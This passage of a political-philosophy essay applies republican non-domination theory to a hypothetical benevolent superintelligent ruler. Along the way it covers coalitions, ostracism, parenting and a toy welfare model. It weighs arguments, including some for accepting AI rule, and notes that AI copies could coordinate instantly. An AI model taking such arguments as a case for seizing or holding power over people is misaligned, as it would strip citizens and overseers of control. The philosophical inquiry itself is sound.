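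These duties do not depend on a company's goodwill, so they come closer to Pettit's standard than METR's access does. But they mostly produce information, and none lets an ordinary citizen get a company's decision reversed. To gain that power, people would have to persuade legislators to do more, while the companies lobby for laws of their own. Anthropic shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints Mowshowitz lists, says the draft would also have made it extremely hard for the government to block an AI company's systems. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

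## A democratic republic, and the price of refusing a master

People who refused a superintelligent ruler would still need a government. Republicans want a democracy whose citizens control the state together, which they say can protect people without dominating them. Simpson argues that even such a state would dominate people, for the same reason that a kind owner's slave is unfree. If he is right, people who refused the ruler would give up its benefits for a freedom that nobody can have.

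### Three masters who need each other's help

Simpson imagines three masters and one slave. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. In one version, one master is eager to attack and the other two are kind and won't join in. They plainly dominate the slave, because he is safe only while both keep refusing. In another version, all three are kind. An attack would now take two changes of heart instead of one, but the slave would still be wise to ingratiate himself with his masters, and their goodwill is still his only protection. Pettit holds that neither ingratiation nor a master's goodwill can make anyone free, so Simpson concludes that the three kind masters dominate the slave too.

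Simpson gives a real-life version. A young Dalit, from the caste once called untouchable, draws water from a village well that upper-caste families also use. Mobs have lynched Dalits for this within living memory. The young man is strong and carries a knife, so no single villager could hurt him. But if an angry Brahmin looks for helpers, his safety depends on the bystanders refusing to join in. Now suppose that every villager has sincerely come to reject caste, and he draws water without worrying. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Simpson says they could drop those convictions as easily as a kind slave-owner could stop being kind.

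The argument then moves from the village to the state:

1. A state strong enough to protect people can also dominate them, unless something outside the state controls it.
2. Only the people can do that, by being able to resist the state together, in the last resort by revolution.
3. Nobody can make a revolution alone, so this power must belong to people jointly, even before they have organized. Holidaymakers who could form a human chain have a similar joint power to rescue a swimmer.
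4. If unorganized people can have joint powers, then any group strong enough to overpower one citizen has the power to do so.
5. Only the group's self-restraint holds it back, and Pettit does not count self-restraint as protection.
6. So either the people dominate every citizen or, if they have no such power, the state does.

An equal say does not protect the victim, since a gang member whose friends turn on him may have had as much influence in the gang as everyone else. Disapproval does not protect him enough either. It stops some thefts but few murders, and anything stronger needs people who are willing to punish, so the victim then depends on them. Simpson adds that machines may perhaps become "sources of unintentional protection," but that people are not.

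### A million masters on one street

Kolodny draws the broader conclusion that if the mere possibility of a hostile will is enough for domination, and a group can have a will, then every group that could unite and overpower you already dominates you. In a passage that Pettit quotes, Kolodny asks whether you would be encroached on if every other will, including corporate and artificial ones, willed to encroach on you, and the answer seems to be yes.

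If any two of a woman's twenty neighbours could overpower her, then 1,048,555 different groups of neighbours could do so, 190 of them pairs. By this reasoning, every one of those groups is her master, and calling the police only adds more. Kolodny means this as an objection to the republican ideal, but a defender of the superintelligence could also use it, arguing that if everyone already has a million masters, there is little reason to refuse one more, especially one that would restrain the others.

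### Joggers, cafés and capable teams

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) agree that self-restraint is no protection, and that domination would be inescapable if every possible group had the powers Simpson describes. But they deny that every possible group has them.

Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two nearby residents could attack her successfully, but none could do it alone. Even if two of them want to, they can't act together until each knows that the other is willing, each knows that the other knows, and they have a plan for where and when to meet. Sounding each other out is risky, because a man who guesses wrong reveals to a decent neighbour that he wants to attack the jogger. Lovett and Pettit call the two men a potential team, because they might become able to attack her together but aren't able to yet.

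A *capable* team has the shared knowledge and the plan, and lacks only the wish to act. The white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century were often such a team. Each knew that if he told a Black customer to get out, the others would back him, and the others knew it too. They dominated the Black customer even when they let him stay.

Lovett and Pettit apply the same test to the people as a whole. Citizens are a capable team against a lawless government if protesters can count on support, civic groups know how to organize, and people remember protests that worked. They may have no such power if the government has frightened them or they have stopped caring about politics. These conditions do not make them capable of attacking a citizen picked at random. The same public-spirited people would probably oppose anyone who tried to recruit a mob against her.

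In the 2026 paper, Pettit argues that a constitution gives the people ready-made plans for voting a government out or taking it to court, but no plan for persecuting anyone. Kolodny objects that the people could simply stop checking the state and let it persecute people. Pettit answers that they would need a plan to stop together, which they don't have.

### Where the reply runs into trouble

The reply works well for the jogger but less well for the slave with three kind masters, who could quickly agree to attack him. Lovett and Pettit concede that he may have good reason to fear and defer to them. They say that his fear comes from the probability that the masters will form a team, not from a power they already have, so he might fail to look them in the eye and still not be dominated. This is consistent, but it offers the slave little comfort, and it makes his freedom depend on whether two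 masters have had a short conversation.

The reply also lets people's freedom depend on their enemies' ignorance. If twenty households on a street each want to drive out the one immigrant family, but each believes it is alone in this, then on Pettit's view the street doesn't dominate the family. Once a survey in the local newspaper shows the neighbours that they all agree, the street does dominate the family, just as the engineer suddenly becomes everyone's master when she finds her old password. Kolodny had raised a similar worry, that a group's power is likely to come to light. Pettit grants that it may, but says this makes domination likely in future, not actual now.

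Ancient Athens is a harder case for the claim about plans. In the fifth century BC, Athenians voted each year on whether to hold an ostracism. If they held one and enough citizens took part, each wrote a name on a piece of broken pottery, and the man named most often had to leave the city for ten years. He got no trial, and he didn't need to have done anything wrong. According to Aristotle, the Athenians introduced ostracism to protect themselves from men powerful enough to become tyrants. So this popular check on power *was* a plan for picking on one citizen. Plutarch tells how Aristides wrote down his own name for a voter who couldn't write and didn't recognize him. The voter wanted Aristides ostracized because he was tired of hearing him called "the Just".

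Pettit can say that a good republic would have no such procedure, and modern constitutions do often forbid legislatures to punish people by name. But then whether the people dominate anyone depends on the details of the constitution and on whether a majority can change them. Lovett and Pettit speak of a "random individual", but mobs rarely choose their victims at random, so it also depends on who the citizen is.

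Even so, Simpson's charge of *impossibility* fails, because a group that has not formed lacks abilities that a formed group has. A weaker claim survives, that free people rely on one another's decency more than Pettit likes to admit. For example, any neighbour who wanted to attack the jogger would be afraid to propose it, because most of the others would be appalled.

Simpson is right that nothing outside the street restrains the street as a whole. But the neighbours' decency protects the jogger in a way that a master's kindness cannot. If one neighbour turns vicious, the other nineteen stand in his way. Although their refusal depends on their own consciences, it is an external check on him, so no neighbour can harm the jogger just by deciding to.

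### A ruler with nobody to recruit

None of this helps a superintelligence, which would already be an agent, would know what it could do, and could make new plans as it went along. Simpson takes from Kolodny a test for whether one agent is in another's power. We imagine that the stronger agent decides to interfere, hold everyone else's will fixed, and see whether the interference happens. Under the superintelligence it always would, but in a working republic it usually wouldn't, even if the agent were the president.

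Splitting the ruler into a million copies, none strong enough to govern alone, would not turn it into a body of citizens. The copies would easily meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions, because each could predict what the others were thinking and they could all agree on a plan almost instantly. AIs would resemble a people only if they really differed from one another and could not easily conspire.

The ruler's defenders could get more help from Simpson's own conclusion. He thinks that because nobody can escape the power of groups, freedom must be compatible with living under powers that only their holders' virtue restrains. On his view, people with strong enough internal restraints do not threaten anyone's freedom, which is why he thinks republics need civic virtue. He is writing about human beings, but if virtue is enough, a superintelligence whose goodwill never wavered should threaten people's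 freedom less than a village that became tolerant a generation ago. Simpson still objects to the kind slave-owner, because he is inclined to think the slave is wronged by having an inferior status and not by a loss of freedom.

A republican must hold that relying on many people differs from relying on one. Simpson says it isn't clear to him why this should matter morally. One answer is that if a neighbour threatens someone, that person can appeal to other people, who can act on the appeal, but if the ruler makes the threat, the person can appeal only to the ruler. This is a better answer than saying only that many people are less likely to turn on someone, because the ruler would be far less likely to do so than they would.

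Other republicans avoid the million masters differently. In *Replies*, Kolodny reports Elena Icardi's argument that his criticisms miss Dorothea Gädeke's version of the theory, which is about "systemic domination". For Gädeke, domination depends on social structures that give some people standing power over others. A mugger in a park therefore doesn't dominate his victim, and neither does a group of strangers who might gang up. This solves the problem of coalitions, but it also seems to imply, oddly, that a superintelligence wouldn't dominate anyone until it had set up institutions of its own, because its power would not come from any human structure.

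Lovett and Pettit grant that total protection against interference is impossible. They ask for enough protection to pass the eyeball test, and for as much more as a society can arrange. A republic would therefore offer a good deal of non-domination, but some people would have more of it than others, and people would need to know what it was worth to them.

### What parents are for

Almost everyone has lived under a benevolent master, as a child. Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, applies the republican standard to parents, who decide where their children live, what they eat and whom they meet. A small child can't control this power, so Gheaus uses Pettit's earlier idea that power is arbitrary when it doesn't have to track the interests of the people under it. By that measure parents dominate their children, and the law allows more domination than children need. In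 many countries parents can refuse a vaccination that would benefit the child, or dismiss a nanny whom the child loves.

Gheaus would still leave parents some of this power, because children need affectionate people, "rather than robots", to look after them, and those people need room to use their judgment. A father who picks the family outing partly to please himself is sharing his life with his daughter, and if inspectors reviewed every such choice, little intimacy would be left. So children have an interest in growing up with people who *could* neglect their interests and get away with it. Gheaus calls the remaining domination regrettable and wants to reduce it by dividing the power among more adults. All small children would go to day care, and each would have something like a secular godparent whom the parents could not send away. A child whose care at home had failed could then turn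 to another adult who knew her.

This is a case of justified domination, and it shows that a republican can value something above non-domination. But even Luck, who relies on it, concedes that benevolent domination may be permissible for children and not for adults. Gheaus extends the justification only slightly to adults. Love gives other people the power to hurt us, and most of us would rather accept that than be safe and alone. But this domination is acceptable largely because adults can choose these relationships and leave them, though they lose something by leaving.

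Nobody could leave the superintelligence. The purpose of the power also matters. Gheaus's argument works because a child can't have intimacy without someone having discretion over her. But a doctor can cure malaria without being able to lock the patient up, and a superintelligence that could design vaccines would not need to govern anyone to do so. The argument has more force for benefits that do need power, such as stopping a war that both sides want to fight. Even then, Gheaus would presumably ask for the least power needed, and for somebody else whom people could turn to.

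In *Having slaves and raising children*, Gheaus points out another difference between parents and slave-owners. A kind owner who reads Pettit can free the slaves, but a parent who reads him can't usefully respond by handing the child to the state. A superintelligence ruling healthy adults looks more like the owner in this respect, unless they had come to depend on it so heavily that they could no longer manage alone.

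### A choice between two societies

Suppose a country of ten million people can accept a superintelligent ruler or remain a republic. The ruler is certain to be kind and would end disease and poverty. In the republic, one person in ten is poor or chronically ill, and the rest are comfortable.

We can score each person's welfare from 0 to 100, and their freedom from 0 (total domination) to 1 (as much security as anyone could have). A comfortable citizen of the republic scores 80 for welfare and 0.8 for freedom. A poor or ill citizen scores 30 and 0.5, since people who are desperate for money can't easily stand up to employers and landlords. Under the ruler, everyone scores 95 and 0. These numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the answer changes with the rule.

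If freedom has absolute priority, the republic is better even if its citizens are poor, sick and miserable, so long as they are slightly less dominated than the ruler's subjects. The republic would also have to close its hospitals if that paid for a tiny improvement in its courts. Hardly anyone thinks freedom has this much priority. John Rawls gave the basic liberties priority over economic gains only in societies with reasonably favourable conditions. Sparrow doesn't think freedom has absolute priority either, since he allows that spectacular enough benefits might justify becoming an AI's pets.

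The alternative is to weigh freedom against welfare. Let *k* be the number of welfare points that moving from total domination to full freedom is worth. A comfortable citizen's life in the republic then scores 80 + 0.8*k*, which beats the ruler's 95 when *k* is more than 18.75. A poor citizen's life scores 30 + 0.5*k*, which beats 95 only when *k* is more than 130, and that is more than the distance between the worst and best lives on the scale. Average welfare in the republic is 75 and average freedom is 0.77, so the republic scores higher on average once *k* passes about 26.

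On a third view, freedom matters only above a threshold. This fits Pettit's idea that a person counts as free once she has *adequate* security. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and anyone who reaches it gains the status of a free person, worth *B* points. The comfortable would lose this status under the ruler. The poor never had it, so they would lose nothing and gain 65 points of welfare.

| How freedom counts | Comfortable citizen | Poor or ill citizen | Average of everyone |
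|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | Republic | Republic | Republic |
| Weighed against welfare | Republic if *k* is above 18.75 | Republic if *k* is above 130 | Republic if *k* is above about 26 |
| Only above a threshold of 0.6 | Republic if *B* is above 15 | Ruler | Republic if *B* is above about 22 |

With *k* at 50, the average life scores 113.5 in the republic and 95 under the ruler, but the poor citizen's life scores 55 in the republic and 95 under the ruler. The comfortable keep their freedom, while the poor bear most of the loss from refusing the ruler. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off therefore has a strong reason to choose the ruler here. The threshold view is harsher still, because it treats a badly paid worker who can quit as no freer than a slave.

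Republicans can reasonably answer that the poor need not stay poor. Pettit already wants laws that give people the means to refuse a bad master. If the republic raised its poor and ill citizens to a welfare of 60 and a freedom of 0.7, they would prefer the republic once *k* passed 50 instead of 130, and they would also be over the threshold. Less powerful AI systems could help with the diseases. If the republic refused the ruler and then left its poorest tenth no better off, it would have a weak case for having refused on their behalf.

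Refusal is also easier to reverse, since a republic that turns the ruler down this year can accept next year but may never be able to undo an acceptance. This is a reason to wait, especially if the ruler's kindness is uncertain. But if the ruler could prevent 50,000 deaths a year, each year of delay would mean 50,000 preventable deaths, and the people who died would gain nothing from the republic having kept its options open.

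### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Economists have measured something that sounds close to the value people put on freedom. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) aimed to separate the value of making a decision from the value of its outcome.

Their participants played in pairs. One player, the principal, could keep control of a risky project or hand it to the other. Whoever had control chose a version of the project and how much costly effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. The principal had to state the minimum effort they would require from the other player to hand over control. At that minimum, the principal should have been indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

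Bartling and colleagues then turned each option into a plain lottery with the same odds and prizes but no decision attached, and measured how much certain money each lottery was worth to the same person. Someone who cared only about the money would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, people valued the lottery from handing over control about 17% more, so the other player had to offer them that much extra before they would give up control. Most participants put some extra value on deciding for themselves.

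Later work makes this harder to read as a taste for republican freedom. Ferreira's *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* reports experiments in France and Japan designed to separate three motives, which were independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries again paid to keep control. Independence from others is the motive nearest to Pettit's, but only self-reliance made a significant difference in either country. In another experiment, teams held the decision. Those that agreed easily put little or no extra value on keeping it, while those that quarrelled put a very high value on it.

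The 17% isn't a valid value for *k*, both because the stakes were small and because keeping a decision is different from being undominated. The principals kept control under rules that the experimenters had written and could have changed, so in a minor way the principals decided by permission, like the staff of Pettit's indulgent employer. People can also give a decision away without acquiring a master, as Andrea does when she hands Bob the key to the drinks cupboard. A citizen who loses a vote on where to put a prison hasn't made that decision, but on Pettit's view she may still be perfectly free.

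A superintelligent ruler could easily satisfy someone who wanted only self-reliance. It could let people run their own businesses, make their own mistakes and choose their own doctors, but they would have these freedoms only as long as it allowed. To test whether people object to this dependence, an experiment would have to let them pay to remove a power they were sure nobody would use. Even a clear result would only measure what people want, which doesn't settle what they are owed.
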